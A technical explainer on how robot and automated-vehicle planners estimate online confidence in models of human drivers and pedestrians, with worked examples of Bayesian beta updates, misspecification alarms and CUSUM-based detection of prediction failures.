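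With a simple model and a monitor, the planner has only one number to update, its confidence in the model, and can do so many times a second. The engineer doesn't need to have foreseen the reason for the unexpected behaviour. Confidence falls whether a driver is avoiding an unseen pothole or looking at a phone. However, the monitor detects only that the model is failing and can't predict what the person will do instead.

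An engineer can model specific departures and also monitor confidence in the resulting model. The risk-aware model and LESS both keep a coefficient like β, so a planner could monitor confidence in either. The evidence supports adding some departures before others. Correcting for near-duplicate options needs no data about individual drivers, and the planner can assign a rough probability to the hypothesis that the other driver has not seen the ego vehicle. Risk preferences and personal habits are harder to justify in a model of oncoming traffic, because the planner rarely sees a stranger for long enough to estimate them and the best evidence comes from surveys, games and simulations. Monitoring is more practical for those departures, if the planner can detect the model's failure within the few seconds it has.

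## Estimating online how far the model can be trusted

A planner can measure its confidence in a human model by comparing the model's forecasts with what the person does. It keeps a belief over several values of β and updates it after every observation. The belief shifts towards large β when the person acts as the model predicts, and towards small β when they act unexpectedly.

### The update, step by step

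Sensors measure where a person is, so the planner must first infer which action took them there. If a car slows from 15.0 to 14.7 metres per second in a tenth of a second, for example, the planner infers that it braked at 3 metres per second squared. Lu and colleagues point out that this inference works only if the motion model allows the action to be recovered from the observed states alone, which earlier papers had not stated.

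Small measurement errors can spoil this step. Calculating an acceleration takes at least three positions. If the positions are a tenth of a second apart and each has a typical error of 5 centimetres, the typical error in the acceleration is about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the deceleration of full braking. The planner therefore has to smooth the measurements over a longer period, which delays the update. Without smoothing, sensor noise looks like erratic driving and lowers the planner's confidence in a model that may be right.

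The planner then uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate how probable the observed action u was at each β on a small grid. Fisac and colleagues, who introduced the method, used about ten values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief b by these probabilities and rescales the result to add up to one:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′)

Finally, the planner mixes in some of its initial belief, the prior b₀:

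b(β) = (1 − ε) b_new(β) + ε b₀(β)

The fading rate ε sets how quickly old evidence loses its influence. Fisac and colleagues let β drift between observations because a person who has walked predictably for ten seconds may be about to step around something. Without fading, the planner would treat β as constant for as long as the person is in view.

The planner averages the forecasts for each β, weighted by the belief. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes β more generally as a parameter that governs the variance of the motion model, so any predictor with an adjustable spread can use the same update, even if it doesn't use the Boltzmann formula.

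### The left turn with a changing β

Suppose the planner in the left-turn example considers β values of 0.1, 1 and 3, gives each a starting probability of one third, and does not use fading. The oncoming driver brakes in three successive observations and then accelerates.

| Observations so far | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Predicted chance of accelerating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 11% |
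| Brake | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 6% |
| Brake, brake | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 4% |
| Brake, brake, brake | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 2% |
| Brake, brake, brake, accelerate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 17% |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. Multiplying the probability of accelerating at each β (0.28, 0.035 and 0.0001) by the beliefs of 0.04, 0.28 and 0.68 gives roughly 0.012, 0.010 and 0.0001, and dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new beliefs. A single acceleration almost eliminates β = 3, because a driver who followed the model that closely would hardly ever accelerate.

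Fading makes little difference with so few observations, but it matters more when the driver has braked for a long time. The next table shows the predicted chance of accelerating after 3 and 20 observations of braking, and how much one acceleration then raises it.

| Fading rate ε | After 3 brakings | Then 1 acceleration | After 20 brakings | Then 1 acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 17% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
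| 0.01 | 2.3% | 17% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 20% | 1.9% | 21% |

Without fading, 20 observations of braking reduce the belief in β = 0.1 to about one in 100 million. The driver would then have to accelerate in six consecutive observations before β = 0.1 became about as probable as β = 1. At a fading rate of 0.01, the belief in β = 0.1 never falls below a third of one percent, and one acceleration is enough to restore it.

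With a fading rate of 0.1, the predicted chance of accelerating never falls below 1.9 percent, so a planner with a 1 percent risk limit would never turn in front of this driver, no matter how long the driver kept braking.

### Estimating β and the goal together

So far, the planner has assumed that it knows the driver's goal. If the driver may instead intend to go through the light, low confidence in the "stop" model is a poor substitute for considering the other goal. The planner can keep a joint belief over every combination of β and goal θ:

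b_new(β, θ) ∝ P(u | x, β, θ) b(β, θ)

Suppose the planner adds a "go through" goal with the rewards reversed, so that accelerating has a Q of 0 and braking a Q of −3. It starts with equal probabilities for all six combinations of goal and β, and then observes the driver accelerating three times in a row. Its belief in "go through" rises to 98 percent, and it predicts another acceleration with 85 percent probability. A planner with only the "stop" goal predicts 28 percent. Its belief has moved almost entirely to β = 0.1, and even β = 0 would raise the prediction only to one third.

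The joint belief therefore distinguishes a wrong guess about the driver's goal from behaviour that fits no listed goal. If another listed goal explains the behaviour, the planner switches to that goal and keeps its forecasts sharp. If the driver alternates between braking and accelerating, neither goal fits and the belief shifts to small β for both.

The cost is the number of combinations. With 10 values of β and 20 goals, the planner has to update 200 probabilities for each person. Fisac and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, which keeps one running estimate of the uncertain quantity and updates only the belief over β:

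b_new(β) ∝ P(u | x, β, θ̄) b(β)

Here θ̄ is the current estimate, which can come from any method. Fisac and colleagues' drone used a running average of the person's recent walking speed. The weakness is that a wrong estimate lowers confidence just as a wrong model does, so the method can't distinguish them. If θ̄ is "stop" and the driver is going through, confidence falls until the estimate changes. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence as the signal to estimate the goal again.

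A full model of several people would also have to represent how they affect one another, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, ignored these interactions and kept a separate belief over β and the goal for each person. They hypothesized that a person who steered around somebody else would appear to depart from the model, which would lower the confidence in that person's forecast. They flew two drones around two people with this method but did not test the hypothesis separately.

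### The original walking experiment

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated drone. They compared inferred β with their two fixed settings, 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) and 10 (almost complete trust). All three versions used the same planner and risk limit. They measured the smallest distance between the drone and the person, and how long the drone took to reach its destination.

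In one set of walks, people went straight to a goal the drone knew about. Inferring β made little difference here. The drone with a fixed β of 10 was safe and fast, as expected, but the one with a fixed β of 0.05 did about as well on both measures.

In another set, people had the same goal but walked around the unmapped coffee spill. With inferred β, the drone almost always kept a safe distance. With β fixed at 10 or 0.05, it came closer to the person and was also slower. At β = 10, this happened because the drone kept expecting the person to walk straight on. The result for β = 0.05 is more surprising and suggests that always distrusting the model is not a safe default.

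In the remaining walks, people visited two goals in the drone's model and then returned to their starting point, which the model did not include as a goal. The smallest distance between person and drone was similar for all three versions, but the drone with inferred β finished several seconds sooner than the others because it could limit its extra caution to the walk back.

Inferring β improved both safety and speed in one condition, only speed in another, and neither in the third. The two fixed values used for comparison were extremes, which made them fairly easy to outperform. An engineer with recordings of the same room could have chosen an intermediate β, and the experiment does not show how much better inference would be than that.

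The drone flew among recordings of people, who could not react to it, so the experiment could not test the method's assumption that people do not react. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a walking person as a demonstration. The drone was small and slow, with a planned speed of 0.25 metres per second in each direction, and a motion capture system measured the person's position about 235 times a second. A car does not have the drone's easy escape routes or such accurate measurements.

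### Running the update fast enough

Updating the belief takes little computation. Most of the work is in forecasting from the belief, because the planner has to consider every action, goal and β at every future step. Lu and colleagues made this faster by sampling. Their program makes 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles, and gives each one a β and a goal drawn at random from the joint belief. It then draws each particle's actions at random according to the Boltzmann formula. The particles do not affect one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can move all of them at once.

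The program leaves the joint belief unchanged during each forecast, because updating it would make the particles depend on one another and hard to run in parallel. It stores the belief as logarithms because repeated multiplication by small probabilities can otherwise round a hypothesis's probability down to exactly zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

A ten-step forecast for one person, with 5 values of β, 10 goals and 96 possible actions, took 8 milliseconds on a GPU, a rate of 125 forecasts a second. The reported 300-fold speed-up compares this with plain Python code on an ordinary processor, which took 2.49 seconds. Compiled code on the same processor took 0.23 seconds, so the GPU was about 29 times faster than a reasonably efficient alternative. Without compilation, the GPU was slower than the ordinary processor.

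The researchers used the method to steer a wheeled robot around people walking between randomly chosen goals in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program produced 11 sets of forecasts a second. With two people and 8 goals, it produced 45 a second while sharing the GPU with the planner.

In trials with several people in the room, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers then ruled out fast walking for anyone standing still, which gives the robot more room but makes the forecast wrong at the moment a person sets off. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. People often adjusted their paths to the robot, although the model assumed they would not. The paper reports no comparison with a fixed β, so it shows that the method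 can run quickly for several people but not that the extra speed prevents collisions.

### Confidence estimates for traffic

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* applies the idea to a neural network that predicts the accelerations of other vehicles. Its β acts as a temperature that multiplies the standard deviations of those predictions, so a small β means high confidence. The researchers compared three grids of β values on recordings from German highways. The first contained only 1, which leaves the network's forecasts unchanged, the second contained 1/2, 1 and 2, and the third contained five values from 1/3 to 3.

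For vehicles changing lanes, forecast accuracy two seconds ahead rose from 30 percent with the single value to 35 percent with three values and 39 percent with five. For vehicles keeping to their lane, it rose from 45 to 49 and 53 percent. In a simulated cut-in that ended in a crash, the estimated collision risk 2.6 seconds before impact was about 20 percent with five values and 10 percent with the unchanged forecasts. In a similar cut-in without a crash, the highest risk estimate was 3 percent with five values and 16 percent with the unchanged forecasts.

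Detecting surprises may account for less of these gains than it seems to. In the examples that the researchers plotted, the belief ended up almost entirely on the smallest β in the grid, 1/3, even during lane changes. The network's own uncertainty was therefore too large, and the method mostly corrected it by narrowing the forecasts. The best β may have been even lower than 1/3. Rescaling the network's uncertainty once, before driving, might have given a similar improvement.

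BIBeR, the planner presented in *Driving is a Game*, instead estimates confidence in its prediction of how road users will respond to one another. It starts with a learned forecast that ignores how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle. It then adjusts the probabilities of everyone's possible paths over several rounds, so that each road user responds to the others. With the adjusted forecast, the ego vehicle can expect another road user to make room, which is dangerous if they don't.

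For each road user, BIBeR estimates the probability c that the adjusted forecast describes the observed motion better than the original one. It treats the distance between the observed and forecast positions as a normally distributed error and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the adjusted forecast was 1 metre from the car's position, the original forecast was 2 metres away, and the assumed standard deviation is 1 metre. The observation is then about 4.5 times as likely under the adjusted forecast, and c rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

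The value of c then controls how strongly the planner adjusts the path weights w in each round, given the reward R for each path:

w_new = w × exp(c R)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with c in place of β. With R = −1.5, one round reduces a path's weight to 29 percent of its previous value if c is 0.82, but only to 76 percent if c is 0.18. When other drivers do not respond as expected, the planner stays closer to the original forecast.

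In simulated traffic, adding the confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, which measures whether the ego vehicle has enough time to avoid a crash. The score improved more in difficult lane changes than in randomly selected scenes. The other scores, including progress and comfort, did not change consistently. The estimate has a narrower meaning than a belief over β because it compares two forecasts with each other, so c can still be close to one when both are badly wrong.

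### How quickly trust is lost and regained

In the left-turn example, the planner loses confidence much faster than it regains it. An acceleration is about 2,400 times as likely at β = 0.1 as at β = 3, while braking is only 2.5 times as likely at β = 3 as at β = 0.1. Without fading, the planner therefore needs nine observations of braking to offset the effect of one acceleration on the odds between these two values. This asymmetry is usually safer than the reverse, but a single faulty measurement can lower confidence as much as a real acceleration.

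How long the planner's belief takes to reach a chosen level depends on what the person does. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses reachability analysis to calculate the shortest and longest times. It treats the belief as part of a dynamical system, in which the person's actions change both their position and the planner's probabilities.

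In one example, a robot has to decide whether a person is walking predictably or at random. A predictable walker goes straight ahead, with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees in heading, while a random walker may turn in any direction at each moment. The robot starts out 90 percent confident that the person is random and must become 90 percent confident that they are predictable. If the person is predictable, this takes at least 3.2 seconds, when they walk perfectly straight. It takes at most 11.2 seconds, when they keep heading about 15 degrees off the straight line, the least informative direction that the analysis allowed for a predictable walker.

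These calculated times depend on the settings, especially how often the robot observes the person. If a robot applied Bayes' rule once per observation with the same probabilities, it would need two observations of perfectly straight walking to trust the person, or seven that only just met the analysis's threshold for predictable walking. The calculation also started from a very pessimistic belief. The useful result is that the same planner may need more than three times as long to trust one predictable person as another.

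*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) studied the opposite case, in which the model is wrong and the robot has to detect the error. The robot predicted that a person in a bookshop would walk to the door, and it considered only β = 0 and β = 1. Starting from equal probabilities, it took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to assign 90 percent probability to β = 0, depending on where the person started. These are the shortest possible times, assuming that the person moves in the most revealing way. At the robot's rate of about two observations a second, they amount to two and six observations.

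Detection took longest in narrow spaces. In the open space near the door, a person who was not leaving could reveal this by walking away from it. In a cramped corner, every available step was consistent with going to the door, so the robot could learn little until the person got out. Lane markings, parked cars and queues may have the same effect on a road, because a driver boxed in by traffic can do only what the model predicts, whatever they intend. The researchers recommend extra caution around people in confined spaces. They also warn that a robot cannot react to unexpected behaviour in time if it replans more slowly than the best-case detection time.

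An approaching car at 40 mph travels 16 metres in 0.9 seconds and 49 metres in 2.72 seconds. A car's sensors can provide observations more often than the bookshop robot received them, so detection may be faster. But if the ego vehicle has already entered the oncoming lane, even a half-second delay may be too long.

A planner can use the worst-case time directly. In the same work, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn left. The car used a contingency plan, which had to be safe for both possibilities for a short period and then split into a branch for each. The researchers calculated the longest time the car could need to become 90 percent sure of the driver's goal, and split the plan at that moment.

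They compared this with splitting after about a third of a second, a rule-of-thumb time. When the planner started with equal probabilities for both goals, the early split led to collisions, and the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped. With the calculated time, the average was 0.55 metres, and it stayed almost the same when the planner's starting probabilities favoured the wrong goal. The car also ended an average of 3.4 metres from its destination, compared with 6.9 metres for a car that stayed safe for both possibilities throughout. The guarantee applies only if the driver has one of the two listed goals and does not act too improbably for that goal.

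### Choosing the grid, the prior and the fading rate

An engineer has to choose three settings before the planner can estimate β, and each has typical symptoms when it is wrong.

The grid should range from almost random to almost perfect behaviour. If its smallest β is too large, the belief concentrates on that value and the forecasts remain too sharp, however strangely the person behaves. In the left turn, a grid containing only 1 and 3 could never predict more than a 3.5 percent chance of accelerating, even if the driver kept accelerating. If the largest β is too small, the belief concentrates on that value and the forecasts stay wider than necessary. The highway predictor showed this pattern, with its belief concentrated on the largest β in its grid. In either case, the engineer should extend the grid. Choosing the values by the action probabilities they produce is safer than copying them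 from another system.

The prior matters most for people who have just come into view. With equal probabilities for β = 0.1, 1 and 3, the oncoming driver must brake in five observations before the predicted chance of accelerating falls below 1 percent. This takes eight observations if the prior puts 90 percent on β = 0.1 and divides the rest equally, and only one if it puts 90 percent on β = 3. A pessimistic prior therefore makes the vehicle hesitate whenever someone new appears. An optimistic prior is harder to notice, because the vehicle drives smoothly until it meets a person who does not fit the model. Bajcsy and colleagues found that an optimistic prior also made the robot in the bookshop slower to detect that its model was wrong.

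If the fading rate is too low, the planner reacts well to new arrivals but slowly to people it has watched for a long time. If it is too high, the forecasts stay wide even around people who behave predictably. The right value depends on how often the planner updates. At ten updates a second, a rate of 0.01 leaves about 90 percent of the old belief in the mixture after one second. At 235 updates a second, it leaves about 9 percent. Installing a faster sensor without changing the fading rate therefore makes old beliefs fade faster.

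Frequent updates can also make the belief too confident. A driver who holds the brake for one second has made one decision, but a planner that updates ten times a second counts it as ten independent pieces of evidence. The five observations needed in the left turn could come from half a second of braking. The highway method makes this worse because each update uses the last two observations, so almost every observation is counted twice. Engineers can compensate by updating less often or by giving each observation less weight.

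Some systems discount old evidence in other ways. Lu and colleagues reset the joint belief to equal probabilities whenever a person leaves a goal, which makes sense in a room where people walk from one place to another. On a road, the end of a turn or lane change could trigger the reset. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that helps a person steer a cursor to a target. The system smooths the goal probabilities with a moving average, which prevents sudden jumps but delays the response to a real change of mind.

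That system's developers set its parameters using 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets, and the same approach would also work for recorded traffic. On 194 other recordings, the system identified the correct target 75 percent of the time after a quarter of the movement, 91 percent after half and 99 percent after three quarters. The early figure matters most for tuning a driving planner, because the ego vehicle has already decided whether to turn by the time an oncoming car has covered three quarters of its path through the intersection.

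## Recognising behaviour that no hypothesis explains

A planner that estimates β and the goal together can also detect when every goal on its list is wrong, which it could not do from an ordinary belief over goals alone.

### Why the least bad goal wins

Suppose the oncoming driver in the left-turn example is looking for a parking space and rolls slowly towards the intersection. The planner lists two goals, "stop" and "go through", and keeps β fixed at 3. In ten observations, the driver coasts nine times and brakes once. Coasting has a probability of 4.7 percent under either goal, so it does not change the planner's belief. Braking is about 8,100 times as likely under "stop" as under "go through", so the one braking observation raises the planner's probability for "stop" to 99.99 percent.

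Under the "stop" goal, this sequence had a probability of about one in 870 billion, whereas braking ten times in a row would have had a probability of 61 percent. The planner loses this information when it rescales the two probabilities to add up to one.

Further observations make the planner more certain of the wrong goal. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that when a finite list of hypotheses omits the truth, the belief concentrates over time on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for infinite sets of hypotheses, so a much longer list does not remove the problem.

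*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect with a simulated robot arm that estimates which goal on a list its operator is reaching for and helps them reach it. When the arm followed the best path to a goal that wasn't on the list, the probability it assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that gave more help as this probability rose would have taken all control from the operator and moved to the wrong place.

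### Low confidence under every goal

The planner can avoid losing this information by considering several values of β for each goal. If all six combinations of goal and β start with equal probability, the belief about the driver looking for a parking space after ten observations is as follows:

| Goal | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 53% | 8% | below 0.001% |
| Go through | 39% | 0.4% | below 0.001% |

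The planner is now only 61 percent sure that the driver is stopping, and it has put 91 percent of its belief on the lowest β. Bobu and colleagues use this pattern as an alarm. For each goal θ, the robot finds the most probable β, and it raises a flag if all of these values are below a threshold ε:

argmax over β of b(β | θ) < ε, for every θ

With ε = 0.5, the alarm sounds for this driver. It would not sound for a driver who braked ten times, because the most probable β under "stop" would be 3, and one goal with a high β is enough to prevent the alarm.

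The rule as stated reacts too quickly, because a single coast makes 0.1 the most probable β under both goals. An engineer can also require, for example, that low values of β make up 90 percent of the belief, which takes eight coasts in a row.

β depends on the scale of the rewards, so Bobu and colleagues gave all their reward weight vectors the same length to make β comparable between hypotheses. They suggest setting ε with a few simulated examples of behaviour, some that the model can explain and some that it cannot.

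### What the robot arm did

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model of their movements used three features: the arm's speed, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to the laptop. The hypothesis space combined 19 ways of weighting these features with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

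When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. Pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop, but the robot still found the right weights. When participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features measured, the robot's belief spread over all 19 hypotheses at the lowest values of β.

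In other experiments, people corrected the robot by pushing the arm while it moved. The full joint belief was too slow to compute during the task, so the researchers estimated β from how efficient each push was. They compared the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-probability of the push depends on β through

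(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose k is 7, one for each joint, and λ is 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down with a squared effort of 4, when 3.9 would have been enough. The estimate is 7 / 0.2 = 35. If the person instead pushes mostly sideways with the same squared effort of 4, when 0.5 would have lowered the cup just as much, the estimate is 7 / 7 = 1. The sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the person probably wants something else.

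The researchers collected single pushes from 12 more people. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature that the person was correcting. The researchers used these data to convert each β̂ into a probability that the robot's features could explain the push. The robot then scaled its learning by that probability. When the probability was low, the robot barely changed its weights and continued with its task.

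A final study with 12 people compared this robot with one that used a fixed β. When people corrected a feature that the robots knew about, the two did about equally well. When people tried to keep the cup upright, neither robot could learn this because they had no feature for it. The fixed-β robot could wrongly change its weight on the distance to the table instead and start to oscillate. Low confidence kept the robot that estimated β from making this mistake, and it ended up significantly closer to the movement people had asked for. Participants also reported less unintended learning with it, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task.

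A robot arm can safely ignore a push that it cannot explain, but a car cannot ignore another car. For driving, the version by Zurek and colleagues is a closer fit, because it measures a whole path instead of a single push:

β̂(θ) = tk / (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions of each action, and cost is negative reward. The excess cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from the present position, minus the lowest cost of the whole trip. Dividing the excess by t allows for the small errors that build up over a longer trip. Suppose a driver chooses only an acceleration, so k = 1. If ten steps of driving have an excess cost of 20 under "stop" and 10 under "go through", the estimates are 0.25 and 0.5. If one goal had an excess cost of only 1, its estimate would be 5.

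### What a low β can and cannot show

β can be low either because a person is pursuing a goal the model doesn't include or because they are pursuing an included goal carelessly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong Boltzmann model. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator with a known goal may appear to have a new one.

The robot arm experiments included a mild case of this confusion. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's cost function was to lower it at once and then move it along just above the surface. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration was ambiguous. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weights with a reasonably high β.

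The pattern of errors can sometimes help distinguish a careless driver, who should err in different ways at different moments, from one with an unlisted goal, who should depart from the model consistently. At β = 0.1, the model predicts that the driver looking for a parking space will coast 34 percent of the time. Someone who really drove that randomly would coast in at least nine of ten observations only about once in 2,300 cases. A low β therefore explains such consistent coasting poorly too, which suggests that a goal is missing from the model. However, this calculation treats successive observations as independent, which they often are not.

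Sometimes a person's goal is missing from the model and the robot fails to detect this. Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the participant's body, but with people in a different starting position. Some of the resulting paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and one of these made the robot highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other participants had moved the cup straight past the laptop. On a road, a driver slowing for a pothole just before the stop line would look much like one stopping at the line, and a pedestrian's path between two listed goals may seem consistent with both.

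Adding hypotheses means fewer goals are missing from the list, but it also makes the alarm less sensitive, because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits a short observation. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem that only more, and more varied, observations can solve. A planner that observes an oncoming driver for a few seconds may never get them.

The person may also have changed their mind. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that allows for this when it works with someone on a shared task. The robot keeps several different sets of the person's recent actions that may still matter and checks each set against the goals it knows. If no set fits a known goal, the robot infers that the person has probably switched to a different goal. A driving planner could make a similar check by dropping its older observations and testing whether a listed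 goal explains the latest ones.

### Alarms for learned predictors

A neural network that predicts trajectories has no explicit reward, so the planner cannot calculate a Boltzmann β for each goal. It can still compare every forecast with what happened. Statisticians call the task of noticing when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently change-point detection. The usual method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score:

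S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(g(e_t) / f(e_t)))

Here e_t is the latest prediction error, f is the distribution of errors in normal conditions, and g is their distribution after a change. An error raises the score if it is more likely under g than under f, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score never goes below zero, so a long period of good forecasts does not delay the detection of a later change. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

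Suppose ordinary errors have a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the engineer wants to detect a 0.3-metre increase in the mean. If errors are normally distributed both before and after the increase, each error e adds 7.5 × (e − 0.65) to the score. The threshold is 4, and four successive errors give the following scores.

| Error (m) | Added to the score | Score S |
|---|---|---|
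| 0.5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | +2.6 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounds at the fourth error. Neither of the last two errors would have been enough alone.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate. For high thresholds, the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the KL divergence between g and f (1.125 in this example). *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that the average time to a false alarm is at least the exponential of the threshold, in time steps. The next table applies both formulas to a planner that receives ten errors a second.

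| Threshold | Approximate delay | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 errors | 5.5 seconds |
| 7 | 6.2 errors | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 | 8.9 errors | 37 minutes |
| 13 | 11.6 errors | 12 hours |

A threshold of 4 is therefore convenient for an example but guarantees very little on the road. A higher threshold delays detection by only a few observations, because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially. A planner that tracks 20 road users needs a higher threshold than one that tracks a single car, because it has 20 chances of a false alarm at every step.

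The engineer rarely knows g in advance, so Guo and colleagues recommend setting g to f shifted by the smallest increase worth detecting. If the assumed increase is too large, the detector can miss a smaller real one. In the example above, if the engineer assumes an increase of 0.8 metres and the real one is 0.3 metres, each new error lowers the score by 2 on average, and the alarm may never sound. If the engineer assumes 0.1 metres, the detector still works, but the delay grows from about four errors to about six.

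These formulas treat successive errors as independent. Forecasts made a fraction of a second apart cover mostly the same future, so their errors tend to be positively correlated, and false alarms can be more frequent in practice than in the table.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Guo and colleagues tested CUSUM on recorded traffic from city streets (ApolloScape and nuScenes) and US highways (NGSIM). Two neural networks made the forecasts. The researchers created changes at known times by slightly altering the recorded track of a nearby vehicle while keeping its motion physically plausible. These alterations increased the average prediction error by 149 percent.

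On ApolloScape, CUSUM took an average of 3 steps to detect the change when it had the full distributions of errors before and after it, and 8 steps when it had only their means and variances. At the same average time to a false alarm, two standard statistical tests took 15 and 50 steps.

However, Guo and Su (2025) found in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that normal errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group. The high-error group made up 6 to 42 percent of the total, depending on the network and the dataset. In the worked example, a stretch of dense traffic with errors around 0.9 metres would set off the alarm at the third error, even if such errors were normal there.

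The detector assigns each new error to the group it probably belongs to, and keeps a separate score and threshold for each group. The table gives its average delay and false-alarm rate for three levels of knowledge about the errors after a change.

| Knowledge of errors after the change | Delay (steps) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 | 0.034 |
| Mean and variance | 9.1 | 0.036 |
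| None | 12.4 | 0.035 |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so a rate of 0.034 means a false alarm about every 29 steps. At ten steps a second, that is about every three seconds, far too often for a car that brakes at each alarm. The results were better in simulations where traffic switched between the two groups at random but tended to stay in each for a while. The average delay was 11.2 steps and false alarms came about 2,200 steps apart, compared with 18.7 and 1,200 steps for ordinary CUSUM. When traffic stayed in one group, the delay was only 4 percent shorter than with ordinary CUSUM.

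The guarantees for ordinary CUSUM do not directly cover errors that switch between groups. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, address this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state (low-error or high-error) changes at random from step to step. Their detector collects errors in blocks of 50 and compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs seen in normal driving. It therefore responds to changes in how errors follow one another as well as in their size. The score for block k is

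W_k = max(0, W_(k−1) + D_k − ζ)

where D_k is the distance between the new pairs and the normal ones, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector needs no assumption about the shape of the errors after a change. The researchers give an upper limit on the delay that grows in proportion to the threshold, and a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm that grows exponentially with it. The delay limit is useful only if the change is clearly larger than the random variation within a block.

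On the three datasets, the new detector's delay was 15 to 35 percent shorter than that of earlier methods at comparable false-alarm levels. When set to catch 95 percent of the altered cases, it also flagged 24 percent of the normal cases on NGSIM, 31 percent on nuScenes and 39 percent on ApolloScape, compared with 36, 43 and 51 percent for the 2025 detector. The new detector took 16.7 steps to detect a change when given no information about the errors that followed it, about the same as a CUSUM with a well-chosen minimum shift (16.4 steps).

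Those delays are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-error block. The paper also mentions a sliding-window version, which may explain the difference, but the paper's delay limit applies to separate blocks.

All three studies measured delay in steps, so how much a delay matters for safety depends on the update rate. Eight steps take 0.8 seconds at ten updates a second, but four seconds at two updates a second. A planner also can't fully score a forecast until the period it covers has passed, which was 6, 12 or 25 steps in the 2024 experiments. Shorter forecasts give faster feedback but may not reveal errors that appear only over several seconds.

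The altered tracks are also a limited substitute for unusual drivers. The researchers designed the alterations to disrupt the networks' predictions, and in the 2026 study they moved each recorded point by at most one metre. A driver with a goal absent from the network's training data may produce much larger errors, or may drive normally until a sudden turn. The alarm does not show whether the cause is such a driver, a sensor fault or an unfamiliar road, and it is also triggered by errors that do not affect the ego vehicle's plan.

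### After the alarm

The mildest response is to widen the forecast for the person concerned. A planner that estimates β already does this as its confidence falls. A planner with a learned predictor needs a separate rule for how much to widen the forecast, because an alarm only indicates that the prediction errors have grown.

The system can also learn the missing hypothesis. When every β̂ was low, Zurek and colleagues' robot left the operator in full control. It then prompted the operator for demonstrations of the new task, learned a cost function from them and added it to its list. In a study, 11 people using the simulated arm each gave five demonstrations of each new task. Afterwards, the robot's help reduced the effort of reaching a new goal but did not make the movement more accurate. For the harder task of pouring from a cup, it both reduced effort and improved the movement.

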